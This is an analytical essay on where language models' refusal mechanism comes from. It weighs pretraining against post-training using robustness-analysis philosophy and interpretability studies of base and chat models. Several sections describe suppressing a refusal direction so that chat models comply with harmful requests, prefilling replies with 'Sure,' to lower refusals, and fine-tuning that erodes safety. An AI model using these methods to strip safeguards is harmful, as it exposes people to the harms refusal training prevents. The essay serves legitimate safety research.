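Levins wanted his models to share a biological core and differ in everything else. Orzack and Sober (1993) attacked this method in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, they argued that models with a common core can't be independent. They concluded that robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

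They also doubted that agreement between theoretical models is evidence about the world. Lehtinen partly agrees in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. He accepts that showing a result follows from many models doesn't make existing observations support it more strongly, but argues that experiments are different because their results are themselves observations.

The refusal study tested real chat models, so its results are evidence about those models. For example, it showed that Gemma can be made to refuse to discuss yoga. The criticism becomes relevant when researchers treat the thirteen models as representative of language models in general.

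In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that when several models of an epidemic all predict that a treatment will work, their agreement supports that prediction only if the models are adequate for the question. Similarly, your weight explains a bathroom scale's reading only if the scale works. Agreement between chat models likewise supports a claim about all language models only if chat models are representative in the relevant way, and under the recipe explanation they are not.

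Levins's method also assumes that the researcher controls what varies, keeping the suspected cause fixed and changing everything else. Chat models differ in size, vocabulary and developer, but they share both the training objective and much of the post-training recipe, so either could explain a finding that replicates across them.

### When varied evidence fails to help

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), which Schupbach cites for its detailed treatment of independent reliability, that two different instruments are sometimes no better than one instrument used twice. Repeated positive results from one instrument can also raise our confidence that the instrument works.

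A simple version of their model shows how. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it gives a positive result at random with probability $a$. After two positive results, the likelihood ratio in favor of the hypothesis is

$$1 + \frac{0.25}{a^2} \;\text{ for one instrument used twice,} \qquad \left(1 + \frac{0.25}{a}\right)^2 \;\text{ for two instruments,}$$

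where 0.25 is the odds that an instrument is reliable. If $a$ is 0.2, the single instrument gives about 7.3 and the two instruments about 5.1. An unreliable instrument would rarely produce two positive results in a row, so seeing them suggests that this one works. If $a$ is 0.5, the order reverses, with 2 for the single instrument and 2.25 for the two.

In the refusal study, the instrument is the researchers' procedure for finding a direction. Its repeated success is weaker evidence if it could easily succeed when there is nothing to find. Separating harmful from harmless requests is easy, so repeatedly making models refuse harmless requests is much better evidence that the procedure works than repeatedly separating the two kinds.

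The calculation assumes that an unreliable instrument makes fresh random errors each time. A badly chosen set of requests would instead distort every result in the same way. Repeating the test does nothing to reduce that kind of error, so a new method would help more. The study that matched harmful and harmless requests by topic therefore did more to address possible errors in the measuring method than testing another model on the old requests would have.

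But even a perfect instrument would not settle the dispute between objective and recipe, since both explanations accept that all thirteen measurements are correct.

### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach thinks the search for independence was a mistake. Scientists often value nearly identical experiments, and he uses the history of Brownian motion to explain why. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* jittering in water. He first suspected something particular to that pollen, so he tried other plants, and their particles moved too. The cause might still have been a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those also moved. Other researchers later varied the liquid, the container and the lighting.

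These experiments were not independent, because they shared most of their features and success in one made success in the next more likely. Each was valuable because it ruled out another explanation. In Schupbach's account, whether a new test adds to the variety of the evidence depends on which rival hypotheses remain. It does if we would strongly expect the result under the favored hypothesis and expect its absence under some remaining rival.

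The same method can expose a false finding. In an example Schupbach cites, biologists using early electron microscopes saw small pouches in bacteria and named them mesosomes. The pouches disappeared when researchers prepared the samples differently, which showed that the original preparation had created them.

Among the thirteen chat models, a second size of Qwen counts against the idea that the direction is peculiar to one size. Gemma and Llama count against the idea that it comes from a quirk in Alibaba's data. The Qwen and Yi models rule out preference optimization as a requirement. Most of the remaining models rule out no further explanations. All thirteen are consistent with the broader explanation that some kind of safety training creates the direction, and researchers have not yet tested a model without such training.

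Lehtinen's rules lead to a similar conclusion. A component becomes less likely to be necessary for a result when the result appears without it, and more likely when the result appears with a new combination of components that includes it. Each additional chat model that shows the result therefore strengthens the case for the objective and the recipe together. He also notes that varying something researchers already consider irrelevant adds almost no evidence, which would apply to testing another size of a familiar model.

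Lehtinen reasonably objects that Schupbach's formal version assumes the favored hypothesis makes the new result nearly certain. Real experiments are seldom that decisive. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, neither result rules out the recipe explanation, but either one changes the odds substantially.

Elimination also works only on explanations someone has thought of. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) notes that unforeseen alternatives have overturned influential arguments of this kind. Suppose we assign a 45% probability each to the objective and the recipe, and 10% to something else. A test that eliminated the recipe would raise the objective's probability to at least 82%. It would reach 100% only if the result also eliminated everything in the remaining 10%, which is hard to establish for explanations nobody has described.

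### Which models to add

A further model adds the most evidence when the remaining explanations predict very different results for it. The table gives illustrative chances for four candidates, starting from even odds.

| Model added | Chance of the finding if rooted in the objective | If rooted in the recipe | Odds, objective to recipe, if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another chat model with the usual recipe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
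| Recent base model, with chatbot text in its training data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Base model trained on text from before chatbots were common | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Chat model with the usual recipe but a different pretraining objective | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 | 7 to 1 |

The base model trained on older text is the best choice in this table. Finding the direction in a recent base model would be harder to interpret, because that model may have learned it from assistants' answers during pretraining. Not finding it there would still be fairly informative, since the model had more opportunities to acquire it.

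Another test is to change the pretraining objective and keep the usual safety training. A diffusion language model, for example, learns to fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of predicting the next one. If such a model had a refusal direction after safety training, that would show that next-token prediction isn't necessary for one to form.

The quality of the test also matters, because a poor prompt could hide a mechanism that exists in a base model. Suppose the test detects the direction only half the time when it is present and never reports one that isn't there. The chances of a positive result for the base model with older text fall from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.45 and 0.1. A positive result still gives odds of 4.5 to 1, but a negative one now gives only about 1 to 1.6. Researchers who report a negative result in a base model therefore need to show that their test could have detected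 the mechanism.

A new model is also more informative if it differs from a familiar one in as few ways as possible. If the direction were missing from a base model with an unusual architecture, older training text and no post-training, any of those differences could be the reason. Like Felsenstein's pairs of relatives, two versions of the same base model, one trained with refusals and one without, would isolate the effect of refusal training much better than two unrelated models could.

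### When both causes contribute

So far the objective and the recipe have been competing explanations, but they could also work together, with post-training building on what the model learned in pretraining. The possible combinations make different predictions:

| Cause of the finding | Objective without the recipe | Recipe without the objective | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective alone | Present | Absent | Present |
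| Recipe alone | Absent | Present | Present |
| Both necessary | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Either sufficient | Present | Present | Present |
| Objective creates it, recipe strengthens it | Weak | Absent | Strong |

All thirteen chat models belong in the last column, where every explanation predicts the finding. A base model belongs in the column to the left, but if the direction is absent there, the recipe might produce it alone or only in combination with next-token prediction. Distinguishing these cases would require a model trained with the recipe but without next-token prediction.

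A test that separates two simple explanations can still provide almost no evidence for or against a mixture of them. Suppose we start with equal confidence in the objective, the recipe and a mixture of the two, and the mixture implies a 0.5 chance of the finding in a model that doesn't share the recipe. If the finding appears in such a model, confidence in the mixture falls from 33% to 31%. If it doesn't, confidence rises to 36%.

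On Schupbach's account, explanations that could both be true still compete if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Brown's vital force and the movement of molecules compete in this way. The pretraining objective and the post-training recipe may not. If post-training works by strengthening something learned in pretraining, we still need pretraining to explain what was there to strengthen. In that case, evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other.

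Measuring the strength of the effect would help more than recording whether it exists. If suppressing a direction reduced refusals by 5 percentage points in a base model and by 80 in its chat version, both models would count as successes in a yes-or-no tally. The difference in size would suggest that post-training had greatly strengthened something already present, provided the base model refused often enough for a larger drop to be possible.

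## Does refusal appear before a model is trained as an assistant?

Many base models refuse harmful requests, some of them about half the time. This disproves the common view, repeated by Arditi and colleagues, that refusal is "developed exclusively during fine-tuning". But a base model can refuse without the refusal direction that researchers find in chat models. To turn down a request for a phishing scam, a model has to represent the request as harmful, be able to write a refusal, and have some mechanism that connects the two. Pretraining could supply any of these without the others.

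### Base models that refuse

In 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The researchers counted refusals by their opening phrases, much as Arditi and colleagues had, so they probably missed some.

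The researchers had to prompt the base models so that an assistant's reply was the natural continuation. Qwen's base model handled the Qwen chat template without trouble, which is surprising because it supposedly hadn't been trained as an assistant. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers relabeled the model's turn "assistant:".

The refusal rate can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The lead researcher later tried Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older public text collection called the Pile. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, it refused 13% of the harmful requests. With an added opening line about a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. Many of these were what the researchers called "incompetent refusals", meaning replies that the model doesn't understand or can't help. It would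 be useful to know how Pythia responded to harmless requests under the same prompt, because a model that declined everything would also score 100%.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did include harmless requests in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. With plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and only 5.5% of the safe ones, so at least this base model refuses selectively. A classifier judged whole replies, so the result doesn't depend on a list of phrases.

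The researchers then wrote the first words of each reply themselves and let the model continue.

| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% |
| "Okay", after a period and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.2% |
| "Okay", after a space | 38.2% | 9.2% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% |

The two versions of "Okay" differ only in punctuation and spacing, yet one led to more than twice as many refusals of unsafe requests. A base model therefore has no single natural refusal rate, since small details like these can change whether it refuses or complies.

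Base models also differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of them in one test, while *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2. The tests used different prompts and requests, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Where the refusals could come from

When the results for the first three base models appeared online, some readers doubted that two of them, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma, were base models in the usual sense. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2 describes pretraining on text written by earlier Qwen models and on "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Alibaba may have done the same for Qwen 1.5, but nobody outside the company could tell. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma also came out after ChatGPT, so the web text they were trained on could include ChatGPT's refusals.

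Filtering could also encourage refusal. Google removed "unwanted or unsafe utterances" from Gemma 2's pretraining text. If a developer deletes documents that answer harmful questions, a larger share of the remaining replies will be refusals, even if the developer adds none. One reader initially thought filtering was the main reason for the results, but withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 refused too.

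Other readers found the results unsurprising. People often decline requests, and a model predicting an assistant's response to a request for help with a crime could reasonably predict a refusal. One reader remarked that a base model would predict fewer refusals from a "henchman" than from an assistant. One of the researchers came to favor a more mundane version of this explanation, that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online.

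Later work supports the suspicion about assistant text, at least for newer models. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the sources of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, each with a paragraph that opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they started the model's reply with "I'm sorry", its activations became more similar to those these documents produce. This is only a correlation, and people often write "I'm sorry" too, but they are much less likely to have written "As an AI".

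In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) started each reply with the beginning of a compliant answer, then checked whether the model went on to refuse or give a warning. Refusals and warnings were more common in the base versions of Qwen 2.5 than in those of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and the researchers inferred that Qwen's pretraining data contains examples relevant to safety. In Olmo 3, refusals and warnings became more common during midtraining, when Ai2 adds instructions and chains of thought to the training data, and again when Ai2 extended the model's context window. Both stages came before SFT.

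Some researchers now deliberately teach safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding safety reflections to the pretraining text reduced the success rate of one type of attack on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version. A future base model might therefore refuse because its developer trained it to, as developers already do with chat models.

Retraining a model without any documents that contain an assistant's refusal, while leaving the rest of the data alone, could settle how much those documents matter. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to study mathematical reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout Olmo 3's midtraining data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting a reply with "Chicken" then raised accuracy on a mathematics test to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% in a model trained on the original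 data. This shows that an association in the training text can give an opening word this effect.

### Models trained on older text

Models trained on text from before ChatGPT offer an easier way to test whether chatbot text is the only cause of refusal. LLaMA 1 is the best-studied example. Its web pages all date from before November 2022, and the rest of its training data probably contained few ChatGPT-style refusals, if any. It still refused about half of the harmful requests it was given.

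LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt. Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 1 on people's conversations with ChatGPT, refused with long moral explanations. When the researchers added the direction they had computed from LLaMA 1's own activations, the model often refused by claiming to be incompetent.

Suppressing a direction also failed to stop LLaMA 1 from refusing harmful requests. It did stop Vicuna when the direction was computed from Vicuna's own activations, but not when it was computed from LLaMA 1's. LLaMA 1 could therefore refuse, but apparently not by the single-direction mechanism that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. This matters because the finding replicated across chat models concerns that mechanism, not just refusal itself.

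The models' low capability makes the result harder to interpret. LLaMA 1 is an old and fairly weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Pythia often produced nonsense. When a weak model says it can't help, it may lack the ability, but a test that searches for refusal phrases will count this as a refusal. A weak model may also lack a clear representation of harmful requests that a researcher could suppress. If newer models differ from LLaMA 1, the reason could be chatbot text in their training data, better training or greater ability.

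Vicuna gives some reason to doubt that capability is the whole explanation. It is LLaMA 1 fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, and that fine-tuning was enough to produce a single direction that controls refusal. The architecture and size stayed the same, so neither prevented such a direction from forming. But fine-tuning also made the model more coherent, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of capability from the effect of training on those conversations.

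Models trained on old text have recently made a better test possible. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a twin with the same architecture trained on modern web pages with the same amount of compute. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several smaller models of this kind, with training text that ends as early as 1875.

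Talkie's training data almost certainly contains no chatbot text, though some later documents slipped through the filters, so the model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. It performs worse than its twin on average, partly because of errors in the scanned text, but about as well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Limited ability is therefore less of a problem than with LLaMA 1.

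Levine and colleagues don't report a refusal test. Such a test would need harmful requests that made sense in 1930, for example about poison or forgery, and a prompt suited to the period, because "assistant" then meant a person. If talkie's base version refused these requests but not harmless ones, and suppressing one direction stopped the refusals, then a refusal direction could form without any chatbot text.

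If only the twin had such a direction, the cause would be something in modern web text. It wouldn't necessarily be text from chatbots, since talkie's data also lacks web forums. Researchers would have to use the base versions, because any refusals in talkie's chat version could come from Claude. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge answers and take part in conversations when they trained that version.

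### Recognizing harm

The clearest evidence of a pretraining origin concerns the recognition of harm. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations, they computed a difference-in-means direction and measured how often a harmful request scored higher along it than a harmless one (chance is 50%).

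The scores were about 90% or higher from the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. Harmful and harmless requests contain different words, and even a network with random weights gives different words different activations. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test requests using different words, the early scores dropped to between 60% and 80%, then recovered during training.

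The most convincing comparison used harmless requests with the same structure as the harmful ones. With these requests, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the scores rose more steadily with training. Anyone who found a "harmfulness direction" in a base model using only ordinary harmful and harmless requests could easily mistake sensitivity to vocabulary for an understanding of harm.

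Maruyama and Pace added these directions to the finished chat model to see whether they affect behavior. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the output incoherent. Directions from around 100,000 steps into pretraining onward, well before midtraining, changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way. Directions from any post-training checkpoint had a much stronger effect. The directions also changed sharply when SFT began.

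Pushing activations towards harmlessness reduced refusals only slightly, so something besides recognizing harm seems to make the model refuse. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Models that lose some of their safety training provide further evidence that a model can recognize harm without refusing. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it refuse less. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after such fine-tuning. A harmfulness detector built from the original model still recognized harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and the less separation remained, the more compliance had risen (rank correlation −0.87). This makes it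 plausible that a base model can also recognize harm without refusing.

### Does the refusal direction carry over?

Researchers can test whether base and chat models share a mechanism by computing a direction in one and using it in the other. If $h$ is an activation, $r$ the direction and $\hat r$ the same direction scaled to length one, the two interventions are

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r \quad\text{(suppress)}, \qquad h' = h + r \quad\text{(add)}.$$

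In the tests of the first three base models, researchers added directions from either the base or the chat versions to the base models. In both cases, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests and also began to refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, suppressing the direction nearly eliminated refusal. The researchers concluded that these two base models already use the same mechanism as their chat versions and that post-training strengthens it.

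Du, Li and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They first computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the base and chat versions had very similar truthfulness directions. On statements about cities, a classifier built on the base model was 96% accurate on the chat model's activations, compared with 95% for one built on the chat model. Adding the base model's direction also switched the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding the chat model's own direction did.

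By contrast, the refusal directions of the two versions had little in common. Du and colleagues took directions from base models and used them in the chat versions, including those of the Qwen and Gemma models from the earlier experiment.

| Chat model | Harmful requests refused | With its own direction suppressed | With the base direction suppressed | Harmless requests refused with its own direction added | With the base direction added |
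|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, suppressing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as suppressing Qwen's own direction, so Du and colleagues' description of that transfer as unsuccessful seems too strong. Another exception was a version of Llama 3.1 whose only post-training was SFT. Adding the base direction made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, though suppressing it had no effect.

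### Why the results seem to conflict

The two groups tested transfer in opposite ways, which accounts for most of their disagreement about Qwen and Gemma. The earlier experiment intervened in base models, often with directions from chat models, while Du and colleagues put directions from base models into chat models. The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested the same ones. The prompts can't explain much of it either, since Du and colleagues formatted them for these base models almost exactly as the earlier experiment did.

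Both results can be true if a base model can already turn activity along the chat model's direction into a refusal, but harmful requests produce little of that activity. Adding the chat direction would then make the base model refuse. Subtracting averages in the base model would find a different direction, which would mostly reflect topic and harmfulness and have little effect in a chat model. On this account, post-training mainly changes what triggers refusal.

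This account fits Llama 3.1 better than Gemma. Llama's base version refused 21% of harmful requests, and suppressing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. Gemma's base version refused often, and its refusals depended on a direction. Post-training must have changed more in Gemma than how often an existing refusal mechanism activates, because otherwise the base direction would have worked better in the chat version.

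The researchers also define "same" differently. The earlier researchers called the mechanism the same because the chat direction controlled refusal in the base model. Du and colleagues called the directions different because the vectors were dissimilar and the base direction failed in the chat model. The chat direction could control refusal in the base model just by making refusal words more likely, which wouldn't show that the base model uses that direction when it reads a harmful request. The effect of suppressing the chat direction in Qwen and Gemma is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

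The contrast with truthfulness may also be somewhat exaggerated. In their truthfulness interventions, Du and colleagues gave every version of a model the same four examples and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". For refusal, they gave each chat model its official template and each base model a makeshift one. In Llama, the most effective direction also came from a different token position in the base version than in the chat version. These differences could make the refusal directions look less alike, but in Gemma both directions came from the same layer and position, and transfer was still poor. Repeating the test with the same prompt for both versions, and with harmful and harmless requests matched by topic, would show how much of the gap remains.

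### Old features, new triggers

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, looked for the parts that post-training uses to build the refusal direction. They trained sparse autoencoders on base models and found that the features also described the chat versions' activations fairly well, which suggests that post-training mostly reuses the base model's features. The fit was especially good for Qwen 2.5, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

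For refusal, they studied Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful rather than harmless requests in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then built an approximate refusal direction from each list and tested both directions in the chat model. Suppressing the direction from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time. Suppressing the direction from the base model's list reduced the share of safe replies only to about 70%, and adding it to harmless requests produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

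Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing features start responding to harmful requests. This fits well with the idea that post-training changes what triggers refusal. However, the 64 chat features reproduced the true refusal direction with a cosine of only 0.51, so they account for about a quarter of its squared length, and the rest could include something that post-training added.

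Galichin and colleagues also call refusal "absent in base models", but the experiments with Qwen, Gemma and Olmo contradict this. The prompt may explain part of the disagreement. Galichin and colleagues gave the base model an instruction followed by a line break, with no label suggesting that an assistant would reply, and read its activations at the line break. They read the chat model's activations at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A base model prompted with "Assistant:" might have shared more than five features with the chat model.

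The evidence that pretraining alone can produce the trigger is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can produce harm recognition or the ability to refuse. LLaMA 1 and Pythia could refuse without chatbot text, and Olmo 3 had a usable harmfulness direction long before post-training. But a direction clearly controlled refusal in only two of these base models, Qwen and Gemma, and both may have learned from assistants' answers during pretraining. The base direction also transferred best in Qwen, whose developer is known to have used instruction data in pretraining its next generation of models.

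LLaMA 1's failure to show a refusal direction would be a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction by itself produces one, unless the failure is just a result of low ability. Even if an older model clearly had a refusal direction, that would first suggest the direction came from human writing, which contains many examples of people declining to help. Testing the objective itself would still require a network trained to predict text that contains no refusals.

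## Does the refusal mechanism change when the training recipe changes?

Researchers train the same model with different recipes to find out which part of post-training shapes refusal. In their experiments, the recipe affected how many directions control refusal, how strongly each one does, and where in the network they matter most, but no change of recipe clearly eliminated these directions.

### Stock openings

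Chat models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

Even base models usually continue a reply as a refusal if it begins as one, a pattern they learn in pretraining. Making the base version of Llama 2 start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. In Gemma's base version, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Post-training can therefore make a model much safer just by making a few opening words more likely. This seems to be roughly what happens, because the chat and base versions differed most in their predictions for the first few tokens of a reply.

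Qi and colleagues attribute this to the usual training methods. People who write example answers for SFT don't naturally write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own answers. Once it opens every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces any other opening, so training has little chance to correct what would come after a different opening. When the researchers changed the recipe by adding examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the differences from the base model extended further into the reply.

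### How identical openings could create one direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026), Andrey Labunets proposes that repeated openings help explain why a single direction can control refusal. He studied OLMo 2 1B, a small 16-layer open model from Ai2.

When the model is about to reply, its last layer has an activation $h$ from which it predicts the first token. Every token $k$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $w_k$. The model scores each token by the dot product $w_k \cdot h$ plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Suppose that the answer in a training example starts with token $r$. The change to $h$ that would raise the probability of $r$ fastest is

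$$\Delta h = \gamma\Bigl(w_r - \sum_k p_k\, w_k\Bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. This pushes the activation towards the vector for the correct token and away from a weighted average of the tokens the model expected.

In a two-dimensional example, the vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "I", $(0, -1)$ for "Here" and $(-1, 0)$ for "Sorry". On a request about phishing, the model gives "I" a probability of 10% and "Here" 90%. On a request about poison, the probabilities are 20% and 80%. If both training answers start with "I", the pushes are proportional to $(0.9, 0.9)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$, which point the same way. If the answer about poison starts with "Sorry" instead, its push is proportional to $(-1.2, 0.8)$, about 101 degrees from the phishing push.

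If nearly all refusals in the training data start with the same token, training on very different harmful requests pushes the model in similar ways. This could easily leave the model with one main direction that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers.

Real training adjusts the model's weights rather than its activations, so the actual change in $h$ depends on how those weights affect each request, and earlier layers change too. The formula also covers only the first token of the answer and only supervised training. Labunets notes that DPO and reinforcement learning use different objectives.

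### Measuring the spread with stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets uses stable rank. If the vectors form the rows of a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its stable rank is

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, and the denominator is the largest part of that sum along any one direction. Ten vectors of length 1 on the same line have a stable rank of $10/10 = 1$. If five of them instead lie on a perpendicular line, the stable rank is $10/5 = 2$.

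The first tokens of a set of refusals can also form a matrix. Each refusal gets a row, with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. Rows for the same token are identical, and rows for different tokens are perpendicular. With $N$ refusals, the squared lengths add up to $N$, and the most that lies along one direction is the number of refusals with the commonest first token. The stable rank is therefore

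$$\text{sr} = \frac{1}{\text{share of refusals that start with the commonest token}}.$$

If 90% of refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, however varied the other 10% are. If refusals are split equally among four first tokens, it is 4. "I cannot" and "I apologize" count as the same opening because both start with "I". For the replies Qi and colleagues collected from Llama 2, the stable rank would be at most about 1.04. Those are the model's own replies rather than its training data, but a model trained on varied openings would probably not be so repetitive.

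A high stable rank in the training answers doesn't guarantee one in the model's activations. Labunets tested this on the finished chat model by pairing 80 harmful requests with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings. As the openings became more varied, the pushes on activations in a middle layer became more spread out. But their stable rank ranged from half to nearly twice that of the openings, so the formula predicts the trend much better than the exact value.

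He also checked whether training on refusals moves activations along the refusal direction. A tiny training step on a refusal moved activations in the middle of the network along this direction, while a step on a non-refusal or on random English words moved them the opposite way. These changes and the activations on harmful requests (measured from the harmless average) had similar stable ranks, around 1 to 3. However, the main axis of the changes matched the refusal direction only moderately, with an average cosine of 0.56, ignoring sign.

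These results fit the proposed explanation, but the tested model had already learned to refuse. A training step that makes a refusal word more likely may just activate the existing mechanism more strongly. The results therefore don't show that similar training steps created the direction.

### When the direction appears

Ai2 has released OLMo 2 1B at several points in its training, so researchers can look for the refusal direction at each stage. Labunets tested these versions on 60 harmful requests. The base version refused few of them, and suppressing its direction made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them and had a direction that controlled refusal. The direction pointed almost the same way after DPO and reinforcement learning, but suppressing it had a considerably larger effect at those stages.

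In these results, a working direction first appears at SFT. They don't show which part of SFT was responsible, because the versions differ in data, amount of training, and training objective. Labunets also notes that his method could have missed a refusal mechanism in the base version.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also supports the view that the refusal direction originates in post-training. It follows a precursor of that direction through 13 checkpoints late in pretraining. The precursor's cosine similarity to its own final form rose steadily from 0.93 to 1, but its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. If post-training had only strengthened this precursor, the two directions should have been much more similar.

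Once SFT has created a refusal direction, later training seems to leave it mostly intact. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested this in four model families by computing a direction after SFT and adding it again after several kinds of further training. The direction kept its effect under every method except one, which steered the model's activations during training. The original mechanism may have survived that method too, in a rotated form. All these models went through SFT first, so the experiment doesn't show that other methods would have created the same direction.

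### Varying the first word

To test the effect of repeated openings, Labunets trained OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. Across training runs, he varied only the refusals, which began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens in nearly equal numbers. By the formula above, the stable ranks of these openings were 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13. He compared the models, each at its first checkpoint to refuse at least 60% of the questions, so that differences in how much they had learned to refuse wouldn't distort the result.

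With more varied openings, the model's activations spread over more directions, especially in the middle and later layers, and suppressing a single direction had less effect. The largest drop in the refusal rate over the course of training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven out of 40 questions.

This is the closest test of whether the wording of refusals affects their geometry, because the model, questions and training method stayed the same. The questions were harmless, so the model's representation of harm can't easily explain the result. A developer's choice of a few opening words seems to affect how concentrated the refusal mechanism is.

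The evidence still comes from one small model and a few dozen questions in English. The model was a chat model that could already refuse, so the new training may have extended its existing mechanism to chemistry instead of building a new one. A stronger test would start from the base model and vary the openings throughout its safety training. Labunets also tested each direction on the same questions he used to compute it, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on new ones.

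The opening words of refusals probably don't fully explain the refusal direction. Refusal directions for different languages are roughly parallel, even though refusals in Thai and English start with different words. If each opening word created its own direction, we would expect the directions to diverge. Perhaps the middle layers represent the decision to refuse in a form shared across languages, and later layers turn it into words.

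### Three training methods on three base models

Released chat models are a poor way to compare training methods because their developers usually don't disclose their safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives this as a reason to train base models instead. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the released models it tested, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and outsiders can't tell which part of its training explains this.

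Son and colleagues had a similar concern in their study of safety and knowledge refusals, so they retrained their models under a single protocol. The order of the steps mattered. Models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second refused harmful requests but lost much of their general ability. Models trained in the reverse order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their other abilities.

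Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made the broadest comparison of methods. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways:

- SFT on ordinary answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the answer follows a chain of thought about whether the request is safe.
- ORPO, a form of preference optimization.

Some results depended on the training method in the same way in all three models. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other methods' directions. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers.

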